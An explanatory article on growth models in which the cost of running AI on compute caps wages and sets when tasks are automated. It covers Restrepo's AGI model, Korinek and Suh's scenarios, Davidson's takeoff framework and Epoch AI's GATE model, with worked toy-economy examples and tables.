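# Growth models in which the cost of running AI caps wages and times automation

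## How the cost of compute can cap a wage

Economists use growth models, which are simplified mathematical economies, to study how output, wages and technology develop over long periods. In several recent models, artificial intelligence (AI) runs on compute, or computing capacity, and can substitute for human labor. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, or in FLOP per second. Each hour of AI work requires compute, so the price of compute can limit the wage for the same work. If a machine can do a job for $30 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than that.

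The same comparison can also determine when firms automate. A machine that costs $300 an hour will not replace a $30-an-hour worker, however capable it is, until computing gets cheaper. People often conflate this effect on timing with the cap on wages, but one can hold without the other. A firm may automate a task as soon as someone works out how, because compute is already cheap enough, and the price of compute will still limit what people can earn at that task afterwards.

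Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create an AI system. Runtime compute, also called inference compute, is what the finished system uses each time it does work. The limit on wages depends mainly on the cost of runtime compute, because that cost recurs with every extra hour of work. Training costs affect whether anyone builds the system.

### The rule for automating a task

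The rule comes from task models, in which an economy produces its output through many separate tasks, each done by people, machines or both. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira studied technologies that save labor but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Nakamura and Zeira, in *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), attribute this to wages, since producers prefer workers to machines where labor is cheap. In their model, a producer mechanizes a task only if the machine's capital cost is no higher than the wage.

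In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added the invention of new tasks for people. Automation in their model makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks. But if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough relative to the wage, the economy ends up automating everything.

Now put compute where the machine was. Call the runtime compute needed to match one human worker on a task its runtime requirement. A firm that knows how to automate the task does so when

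runtime requirement × price of compute < wage.

The left-hand side is the wage ceiling. Once firms can buy as much compute as they want at that price, the wage for the task cannot stay above the ceiling.

Firms face costs beyond compute. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count retries in the compute requirement and add the human time spent reviewing and correcting the result. If review takes 12 minutes for every hour of work replaced, automation saves money only when compute costs less than 80% of the wage. The wage ceiling is then 1.25 times the compute cost, and 30 minutes of review raises it to twice the compute cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats inference as a relatively small part of the cost of automating work with computer vision. In such cases, a rule that counts only running costs makes automation look cheaper than it is.

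### A ceiling in dollars

Take a price of $2 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is a round number for the sake of arithmetic, not a market quote. The harder number is the runtime requirement, and a common stand-in for it is the computing power of the human brain. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, citing a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and a 2020 report from the funder Open Philanthropy. At the stipulated price, that puts the wage ceiling between $20 and $2,000 an hour. (Later in the same chapter his lower figure is 10¹⁵, which would make it $2.)

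For someone who earns $50 an hour, a $20 ceiling is already below the wage, while a $2,000 ceiling is 40 times the wage and puts no pressure on it. But if the price of compute halves every year, the $2,000 ceiling falls fortyfold, to $50, in about 5.3 years. At that pace, the hundredfold uncertainty about the brain changes the date when the ceiling reaches a given wage by less than seven years.

The brain is a weak guide to how much computation any particular job needs, though. An AI system does not have to work the way neurons do, and it might need far less computation than a brain for bookkeeping and far more for plumbing. The wage ceiling also applies only once someone has an algorithm that can do the job.

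### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, wrote his chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI. It starts from one equation. For each kind of work,

work done = labor + compute / α,

where α is the runtime requirement. If nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. Restrepo makes two assumptions about the future. The first is that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He includes physical work, by counting energy along with compute, and he includes work that seems to need a human touch, on the grounds that enough extra compute could make up for its absence. The other assumption is that the stock of compute grows without limit.

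He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so output cannot keep expanding unless this work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, logistics and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and says the work of academic economists may be another. His first result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

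A toy economy with made-up numbers shows why that transforms wages. Output is the square root of the product of task one and task two, so both tasks are essential. There are 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute. At first machines can do only task two, where one unit of compute replaces one worker. People therefore do task one, and output is √(100 × 10,000), or 1,000. An extra worker would add about 5 to output, so in a competitive market the wage is 5. Because labor and compute are multiplied together, more compute makes each worker more valuable.

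Then someone finds a way to do task one with compute, with one unit again doing the work of one worker. People and units of compute are now interchangeable. The economy has a single pool of 10,100 units, splits it evenly between the tasks and produces 5,050. An extra worker adds 0.5, the same as an extra unit of compute. Output has risen fivefold and the wage has fallen by nine-tenths. Another million units of compute would raise output by half a million but would not change the wage.

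Restrepo proves a general version of this. Under his assumptions, once firms have automated all the bottlenecks, output becomes

output = A × (compute + the workforce measured in compute),

plus a limited contribution from any supplementary work that only people do. A is the price of compute in terms of output. To measure the workforce in compute, he takes each skill's most computationally demanding task and asks how much compute it would take to replicate a person there. People specialize in that task because it saves the most compute, and their wage is A times the amount saved.

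The cap also applies to supplementary work. If a hotel receptionist earned more than it would cost to replicate her work with compute, someone would move compute into reception work. Receptionists keep this work to themselves only because there are enough of them to hold the wage below that cost.

Wages stay positive because compute is scarce and a person who does some work frees compute for other uses. But the labor share, the fraction of total income paid as wages, still approaches zero, because the workforce is worth a fixed amount of compute while the total stock keeps growing. The owners of that stock receive the rest of the income.

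That end state may be a long way off. Restrepo puts today's total compute at 10²¹ FLOP per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second each come to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. On his figures, compute has to grow by a factor of roughly 8,000 to 8 million to match the human total.

### Scarce compute or missing algorithms

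How the economy gets there depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo describes two extreme cases.

In a compute-limited transition, the algorithms are discovered early, but firms wait to use them until running them costs no more than paying workers. This happens in the toy economy if task one takes 1,000 units of compute per worker and the other numbers stay the same. At the moment of discovery, a unit of compute is worth 0.05, so replacing a worker would cost 50 and save a wage of only 5, and no firm does it. As compute accumulates, its price falls and the wage rises, until the cost of replacing a worker equals the wage when the stock reaches 100,000 units. The wage is then 15.8, and it stays there while output continues to grow.

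| Toy economy with 100 workers | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 units, machines can do task two only | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 units, task one takes 1 unit per worker | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 100,000 units, task one takes 1,000 units per worker | 3,162 | 15.8 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 units, task one takes 1,000 units per worker | 17,393 | 15.8 | 9% |

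With many tasks, the wage path is bumpier but has no sudden breaks. Firms automate the tasks within a skill in order, from the lowest runtime requirement to the highest. Each time they automate a task, the wage for that skill falls with the price of compute while workers move to their remaining tasks, and then it recovers. Total wages rise throughout.

In an algorithm-limited transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how. Employment in that task drops at once. The wages of workers who can move to other tasks may jump up or down, depending on how much the discovery raises productivity. When the last task within a skill is automated, the wage always falls. Workers with that skill lose the premium they earned for doing something essential that no machine could do, and then earn only the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. The toy economy's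 drop from 5 to 0.5 is an example. In some other task models, wages can collapse before automation is complete.

The price of compute therefore caps wages whether or not compute is the scarce resource, but it determines when automation happens only when compute is scarce.

Actual economies will probably mix the two. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect some tasks to be automated only once algorithms improve, and others only once compute gets cheaper. They think this could take a long time, citing an estimate that people will remain cost-effective for decades at tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation falls by 50% a year. The cost in the dollar example fell at the same rate, from $2,000 to $50 in about five years. But the computer vision estimate concerns the cost of automating a task, of which inference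 may be only a small part. Thompson and colleagues add that if costs fall slowly enough, investment in compute might level off, and Restrepo's assumption of endless growth in compute would fail.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that machines cannot be the best choice for everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up least to make, so even a person who is worse than everyone else at every job has one. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay that the economics writer Noah Smith published on Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, applies this idea to AI. Compute is finite at any given moment, so putting AI on one job means taking it off another, whereas human work uses no compute. Smith imagines a gigaflop of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering.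 A human doctor would produce only $200 in that hour, but she should still see the patient because that frees the compute for electrical engineering, where it produces more value.

Restrepo replies that if AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would grow with the stock of compute but medicine would not grow. If medicine is a bottleneck, its value rises until it is worth moving some compute into it, and AI ends up doing both. He adds that David Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, with two countries and two goods, requires only one country to specialize completely. A country that is large enough, as AI is in this analogy, makes both goods and sets their relative price.

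In Restrepo's model, people still specialize by comparative advantage, doing the work that saves the most compute, but this doesn't raise anyone's wage above the ceiling. Smith gives the example of a doctor who does $200 worth of work. If a gigaflop does $1,000 worth of doctoring, a fifth of a gigaflop could match her, but that fifth could earn $400 in engineering. She keeps her job because she costs less than the compute that would replace her.

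Smith and Restrepo disagree mainly about the value of compute. In Noahpinion, Smith expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would raise the ceiling on wages too. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute falls toward a constant as compute accumulates. His extension in which AI does scientific research partly supports Smith's view. Knowledge grows along with compute and makes every input more productive, so Restrepo's output equation implies that wages keep growing, though more slowly than output. If compute grew by 20% a year and ideas got harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for Restrepo's parameter), wages would grow by about 10% a year and output by about 30%, and the labor share would still go to zero.

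### Whether workers as a group gain

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they would be in an economy with no compute. Suppose a representative slice of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way. They would produce as much as such workers did before. If they contributed less than that to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy it would already have happened. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least equal to what they would produce in the zone.

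The proof needs labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo says. If production also needs land or energy, the zone has to compete for them with an economy full of machines. Barnett (2025) builds a pessimistic case on this in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. When land is fixed, adding ever more AI workers and capital eventually lowers what each additional worker produces. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at subsistence, because people cannot work for less than it takes to feed them. But an AI system might need far less energy than a person, so wages could fall further. Barnett points out that comparative advantage means people will have some work, but not that the pay will cover food. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds do not come from his equations,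 but the mechanism is sound, and Smith accepts a version of it. Smith gives the example of horses, which were displaced when the land and care they needed became more valuable in other uses.

Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, combined income from wages and land would still rise. But workers who own no land might not benefit much from that rise.

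The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In the toy economy without compute, 100 workers produce 50, or 0.5 each, which is also what they earn after their wage has fallen from 5. They have lost nine-tenths of their income, but the theorem still holds because it compares them with workers who never had computers, whereas today's workers already have them. Thompson and colleagues make this point, calling the gains to workers "much less assured" and saying it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would help them. They note that wages have historically dropped when automation has mostly replaced workers' most expert tasks.

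### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that things people find effortless, like walking or picking up a cup, often take far more computation than things they find hard, like logic. In a short note, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (September 2025), Bara uses the paradox to argue that labor could keep a lasting share of income. If machines remain unable to do some essential physical task, people will keep doing it, and their work will become more valuable as the rest of the economy grows.

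Restrepo's model already allows some types of task to cost more to automate than others, although Bara presents this as relaxing an assumption that they all cost the same. Restrepo's α differs from task to task in the first equation, and he measures a skill's worth in compute by the highest α among its tasks, which would be unnecessary if they were all equal. The July 2025 draft, Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, had the same equation before the note appeared. Physical work that is costly to automate also fits in the model, and firms automate it last in a compute-limited transition.

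In Bara's model, labor keeps a lasting share of income only if α is infinite for some essential physical task or compute stops growing. Either condition drops one of Restrepo's two assumptions. Bara's numerical example keeps both assumptions, and its result matches Restrepo's. In the example, physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and start on physical work after about 92. In between, labor gets half of all income.

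His table then shows the labor share at zero by year 100, which is too early. By Restrepo's formula it would still be about 17%, because the human workforce is worth 10³⁰ FLOP a year in this example and the computers supply only 4.85 × 10³⁰. A large α is enough to keep labor's share at half of national income for eighty years, which would make a substantial difference to anyone alive then. The share would be permanent only if compute stopped growing, or if no amount of it could ever do some essential physical job.

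## Wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Restrepo's results mostly concern where wages end up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also model the path wages take. Wages collapse within 20 years in three of their four simulations, but later recover in one of those three.

Korinek and Suh rank every task by its complexity, which they measure by the compute needed to perform it. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar ranking in its GATE model. Machines can do any task ranked below a threshold called the automation index, while the tasks above it still require people. The index grows exponentially, like the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law.

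Korinek and Suh treat this growth as exogenous, so nothing that happens in their economy can speed it up or slow it down. Once the index has passed a task, one unit of capital does as much of that task as one worker, whatever the task's complexity. A task that takes a million times as much compute as another therefore becomes automatable later, but replacing each worker then takes no more capital.

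Compute therefore determines when firms can automate a task, but it does not affect their decision whether to do so. In Restrepo's rule, a firm compares the wage with the runtime requirement times the price of compute, whereas in Korinek and Suh's basic model it compares the wage with the return on capital, which is the cost of renting one unit. Wages start well above that return, so firms automate each task as soon as they can. Although the basic model includes compute, it behaves like Restrepo's algorithm-limited transition.

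### When labor stops being scarce

Tasks in this economy are complements. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5 in the simulations. At that value, output equals a productivity level A times the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task, an average that small values pull down.

Suppose machines can do a share a of all tasks, and the economy has K units of capital and L workers. Spread evenly, the capital comes to K/a per automated task, and the workers come to L/(1 − a) per remaining task. That gives

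output = A / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L).

While K/a is larger than L/(1 − a), the human tasks are the ones in short supply. An extra worker then adds more to output than an extra unit of capital, so the wage is higher than the return on capital. But each new round of automation spreads the capital more thinly and crowds the workers into fewer tasks. The two amounts become equal when

a = K / (K + L).

Beyond this threshold, human-only tasks would get too much labor if everyone stayed in them, so some people go back to tasks that machines can also do. Every task then gets K + L units of work, and output is A × (K + L). An extra worker adds A to output, the same as an extra unit of capital, so both earn A.

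The threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution. Even if the remaining human tasks are essential and irreplaceable, labor is no longer scarce once there are enough workers to do them.

### Why wages rise first

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with one unit of labor, 4.6 units of capital, A equal to 0.5 and 60.8% of tasks already automated. They chose the capital stock and the automated share so that workers initially receive 66% of income. The results below come from putting these values into the equations and holding capital fixed while automation spreads.

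| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 60.8% (start of the simulations) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 2.71 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 82.1% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two effects produce the hump. Automating a task replaces scarce labor with plentiful capital, which raises output and makes the complementary human tasks more valuable. This productivity effect shrinks to zero as the economy approaches the threshold, because by then capital is no more plentiful per task than labor. The displacement effect comes from the same workers crowding into fewer tasks, and it keeps getting stronger. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find a similar pattern in simulations with complementary tasks and fixed capital, where wages rise until displacement cancels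 the gain.

Wages can fall much more steeply than in the table. Korinek and Suh also try an economy with ten times as much capital as labor and an elasticity of 0.2, which makes tasks much harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise almost continuously until machines do about 80% of tasks. As the share machines can do goes from about 83% to ten-elevenths (about 91%), wages fall by roughly 85% to their lowest point.

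How close the real economy is to the peak is disputed. The simulations start just past it, so any early wage growth in them has to come from new capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that the maximum wage, and the labor share at which it occurs, depend only on the ratio of capital to labor. It also estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages, which would put the economy before the peak. In the calibration above, labor starts with 66% of income and the wage peaks at 71%. The US labor share was 58.4% in 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in the paper, so the two put the peak at different labor shares. This difference affects what to expect from the next few years of automation, but not the wage at the end.

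### A collapse to where wages began

The wage falls by roughly 64% between the start of the simulations and the end point, from about 1.40 to 0.50. But 0.50 is also the wage in the table's top row, where machines do nothing, so full automation takes away exactly what workers had gained from partial automation.

The collapse in wages can largely be reconciled with Restrepo's more hopeful theorem because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without compute, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do most tasks. Their workers end up earning exactly the no-automation wage because everyone is identical and every automated task takes one unit of capital per worker. In Restrepo's model, people whose work would take a lot of compute to replicate can still earn more than that.

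### The race between automation and capital

The table holds capital fixed, but in the full model households save and invest. More capital raises the threshold K/(K + L), and wages can avoid the collapse if the threshold stays ahead of automation.

Here, the speed of automation is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It stays constant if task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of increasingly complex tasks. A thicker tail leaves more hard tasks at every stage, so it slows automation, just as slower growth of the index does.

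Capital has a speed limit of its own. Its long-run growth rate cannot exceed

(A − discount rate − depreciation rate) / η,

where η measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to consumption that grows. With the paper's values this is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, or 18% a year.

If machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, capital grows fast enough to keep up, and wages grow at twice the rate of automation. The factor of two comes from the elasticity of 0.5. When capital is plentiful, the wage is proportional to 1/(1 − a)², where 1 − a is the share of tasks left to people, so a 1% drop in that share raises the wage by about 2%. When machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow 18% a year.

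At automation rates between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth because there is too little new capital to make use of it. Wages grow by 12% a year when the automation rate is 12%, but by only 4% a year when it is 16%. Above 18%, automation overtakes the threshold, and wages fall to 0.50 and stay there.

Korinek and Suh state that the labor share goes to one in the range between 9% and 18%. This appears to be a slip. Output in that range grows at 18% a year and wages grow more slowly, so the labor share must go to zero, and their own proof has capital's share going to one. Workers can still get steadily richer as their share of income approaches zero.

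*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) supports the more general point that labor income can survive even as automation approaches 100% of tasks, if enough capital accumulates or if technology makes the remaining workers sufficiently more productive.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because they depend heavily on A. A value of 0.5 means that a unit of capital in a fully automated economy earns 50% a year before depreciation. If A were 0.3 and the other values were unchanged, the limit on capital growth would be 8% a year. Wage growth would peak when machines took over 4% of remaining tasks a year, and wages would collapse if that rate exceeded 8%. Korinek and Suh call their parameters standard in the literature and present the simulations as illustrations.

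### Four simulations

In the business-as-usual simulation, task complexity is unbounded and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and capital income rise roughly together, though the labor share falls slightly.

The two AGI simulations assume that task complexity has an upper limit, as it would if the brain's computing capacity limits what people can do. Machines can then eventually perform even the most complex tasks. Korinek and Suh assume this takes 20 years in one simulation and 5 in the other, following predictions by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

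In both simulations, machines take over the same number of tasks every year, which is a growing fraction of the tasks that remain. In the 20-year simulation, that fraction starts at 5% a year and passes 9% after about nine years and 18% after about fourteen. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse after about year 14, well before machines can do everything. In the five-year simulation, the fraction starts at 20%, and wages collapse after about three years.

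Once labor is no longer scarce, growth rises toward 18% a year, and it accelerates sooner in the five-year case. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses Korinek and Suh's work as one benchmark for its most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. At 18% a year, an economy would grow by that much in under two years.

The last simulation models a bout of automation, in which machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks but a long tail stays unautomated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year simulation. Investment continues, though, and around year 9 there is enough capital for labor to become scarce again. Wages then climb above 0.50 and keep growing. An endless supply of harder tasks doesn't prevent a collapse if automation is rapid, but it lets wages recover.

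### When compute is the scarce kind of capital

The model so far assumes that any unit of capital can move to any automated task. But a truck cannot run a language model, and Korinek and Suh extend the model to capital that is specific to its task. They apply this extension to a sudden advance that makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the computers to do them.

Suppose another 10% of all tasks in the calibrated economy become automatable overnight. At first there is no compute for them, so people keep doing them at a wage of 1.40. A unit of compute can replace a worker, so it also earns 1.40. A unit of ordinary capital earns 0.16, so all new investment goes into compute.

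Each unit of compute now has the same effect as an extra worker, because it can only do the work people are doing. The wage and the return on compute fall together to 1.12, when the last people leave the newly automated tasks. After that, more compute makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so the wage recovers while the return on compute keeps falling. When the return on compute has fallen to that on other capital, 0.27 in this example, the wage is back to 1.33. It returns to 1.40 once the total capital stock has grown by 22%.

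In this version, the price of compute caps wages during the first phase, and the stock of compute determines how quickly machines replace people. Wages can fall even though compute is scarce. In Restrepo's compute-limited transition, total wages rise throughout, but compute in his model can also help with work that machines already do. AI chips probably fall between these two assumptions, since the same chip can run many kinds of software but cannot do the work of a warehouse.

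### Land, research and reserved jobs

A fixed resource such as land or minerals makes the outcome worse for workers. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual simulation, wages grow forever without such a resource. When it receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. Returns diminish, as in Barnett's argument about land, and in this model they fall until saving more is no longer worthwhile. Capital then stops growing and automation overtakes it, however thick the tail of complex tasks.

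The wage ends up equal to the discount rate plus the depreciation rate, or 0.14 with the paper's values. That is below the wage with no automation, so the reconciliation with Restrepo fails here, as we would expect from his condition that labor and compute be the only scarce inputs. Korinek and Suh do not count chips or chip factories as fixed, since people can build more of them, but some of the raw materials might be fixed.

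Automated research pushes the other way, as it does in Restrepo's extension. It raises A, and the wage never falls below A in the main model. Growth can then feed on itself. In the version Korinek and Suh analyze, this happens once the automated share of research tasks exceeds

(1 − automated share of production) × (1 − θ),

where θ measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. If machines do 90% of production and θ is zero, automating just over 10% of research is enough. Output and wages in their simulation become infinite shortly after year 10, which of course can't happen. The condition is so easy to meet partly because the research equation lets tasks replace one another more readily than production tasks do in the main simulations. Korinek and Suh themselves expect fixed resources to slow both production and research eventually, but they do not combine the two extensions,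 so the model leaves open which would win.

In another extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can perform. Those whose abilities the automation index has passed earn only the return on capital, A, while the rest remain scarce and may earn more than before. If neither task complexity nor skill has a limit, pay could rise without end for a shrinking group at the top while almost everyone else's stays at A.

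Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which Korinek and Suh call nostalgic jobs. In their 20-year simulation, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone until about year 14 and then limit it to 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. At exactly that pace of automation, the formula for the labor share still gives zero in the long run.

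## When tasks are automated in Davidson's model and GATE

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, machines improve at a fixed pace, and a digital worker takes the same amount of capital whatever the task. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and the team at Epoch AI each built a model in which investment drives the improvement. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. People can use that compute to train more capable systems or to run existing ones.

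### Davidson's two requirements

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could finish within a year if they prioritized it. "Automate" means there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone doing the task.

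Nobody has to have deployed the AI, though. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do 100%, but about ten years to go from being used for 20% of them to being used for over 95%.

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10³² would be enough for 20% of tasks. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for its size is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests it is about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of about two orders of magnitude.

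For the runtime requirement, Davidson uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each digital worker, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The 10³⁶ FLOP used in training would therefore run one digital worker for about 3 trillion years. An economy that can do that much computation in a year could spend the next year running about 3 trillion digital workers. Davidson's own estimate, which uses some further assumptions, is 10 trillion. This is why he finds that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck.

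Davidson does not focus on wages. In his model, the cost of labor matters through two requirements: automating a task must be profitable, and there must be enough compute to replace people cheaply. With trillions of digital workers available, the compute requirement rarely delays automation.

### Automated research

If people did all the research, Davidson's full model would take about 12 years to cross the four orders of magnitude. But AI also automates research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the next round of automation and cuts the time to about 5 years. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can focus on the other half and at least double the total work done. With unlimited AI labor, the gain in his simplified example could reach eightfold, at which point the tasks still done by people prevent any further increase.

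The median across 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions is lower still, at 2.9 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.8 and 12.5 years. It is below 5 years mostly because the typical gap in the simulations is smaller, at 3.3 orders of magnitude, and because AI research is easier to automate than other work in some of them. When Davidson lowers the median training requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median transition falls to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moves from 2043 to 2034.

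All this assumes that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for abilities that enough compute could have produced without them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its model, makes the same assumption and criticizes it. Some discoveries reduce the compute that existing abilities need, while others make new tasks possible without saving much compute, and a single measure cannot distinguish them. Davidson acknowledges the assumption and says his framework leaves out new algorithmic paradigms. He finds the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but gives about a 6% chance to a substantial jump near human level and allows for this in his personal forecast.

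### How GATE automates a task

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) ranks all tasks, including physical ones, from easiest to hardest. Machines can do 10% of them at the start. By default, no more tasks are automated until training compute, adjusted for extra thinking time, reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of all tasks, until machines can do everything at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

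The number of digital workers on a task is the runtime compute assigned to it divided by the task's runtime requirement. The easiest task requires 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, a figure loosely based on early software for reading printed characters. The requirement rises exponentially with difficulty to 10²⁴ FLOP a year for the hardest task, which is an estimate for the human brain raised 10- to 100-fold because brains are so efficient. This is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly three times Davidson's figure.

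A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximizes people's welfare over time, decides how to use the compute. Training expands the range of tasks AI can do, but compute used for training cannot also run digital workers. The planner also divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software.

### Training less and thinking longer

An AI system can often make up for less training by using more compute when it runs, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in runtime compute can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute, up to 100,000 times the normal runtime compute. The hardest task therefore becomes possible after 10³⁴ FLOP of training, about 300 times less than it would need at normal runtime compute.

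At that point, running it takes an extremely large amount of compute. The table applies GATE's formula to the hardest task and assumes that the economy's compute for one year equals all the training compute used so far.

| Training compute so far (FLOP) | Runtime requirement, hardest task (FLOP a year) | Digital workers one year's compute could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 10²⁹ | 100 thousand |
| 10³⁵ | 10²⁷ | 100 million |
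| 10³⁶ | 10²⁵ | 100 billion |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | 10²⁴ | 3 trillion |

Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers on this task would take about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP of training. So although thinking longer makes the task technically possible with two and a half orders of magnitude less training, it saves only one order of magnitude if the aim is a workforce of that size. Davidson thinks the same trade could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years.

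The economist Ben Golub questioned this part of GATE in a review that Epoch AI published. The largest models generally cost the most per token, the unit of text they process, so a larger model saves compute only if it solves problems in fewer steps. Golub asked for an explicit argument that larger models do solve problems in fewer steps.

### Which limit sets the timing

GATE's default values let us compare three obstacles to automating the hardest task: training the system, paying for each digital worker, and having enough compute to run many of them.

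A dollar of hardware provides 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, so a digital worker for the hardest task needs $1 million of hardware. With 30% depreciation and 5% interest, that hardware costs about $350,000 a year. If workers receive 65% of the model's $110 trillion world output, average pay is about $20,000 a year. The digital worker costs about 17 times that, so it is too expensive to replace a human worker.

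The cost of running AI is already low enough for most tasks. For each of the easiest 86%, meeting the runtime requirement would cost less than $20,000 a year, if anyone could train a system to do the task.

The training requirement is much further from being met. The largest training run at the start of the model uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full requirement is 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Meeting it in one year with the initial hardware and algorithms would take about $3 quintillion worth of chips, roughly 29,000 times annual world output.

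| Obstacle | At the start | Needed | Shortfall in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 10.8 |
| Runtime compute, for 3.6 billion workers on the hardest task | 10²⁸ FLOP a year | 3.6 × 10³³ FLOP a year | 5.6 |
| Annual cost of one digital worker | $350,000 | $20,000 | 1.2 |

The initial runtime stock would support only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task. Requiring enough to replace the whole workforce on that one task is an extreme standard, but the stock is still 4.2 orders of magnitude too small if the workers are spread evenly over all tasks.

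Cheaper computing helps with all three. At GATE's initial rates, hardware per dollar doubles every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. Together, these improvements would bring the digital worker's cost down to $20,000 in under four years. Without an increase in hardware spending, they would take about 31 years to close the training gap, even if the rates never slowed. The cost of running the system would therefore stop being an obstacle long before anyone could train it.

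Building compute quickly costs more, and GATE includes steep penalties for it. If the initial 10²⁸ FLOP a year is the whole stock, it is worth $10 billion at the price above. The default first-year investment of $200 billion would then add $13 billion worth of compute, and the last unit added would cost about 45 times the normal price. At that price, the worker's cost is nearly three orders of magnitude too high, which is still a much smaller gap than the one for training.

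In GATE, as in Davidson's model, training mostly determines when a task is automated. The total supply of runtime compute then affects how quickly digital workers spread, and the cost per digital worker matters mainly for tasks that AI can do only by running for a very long time.

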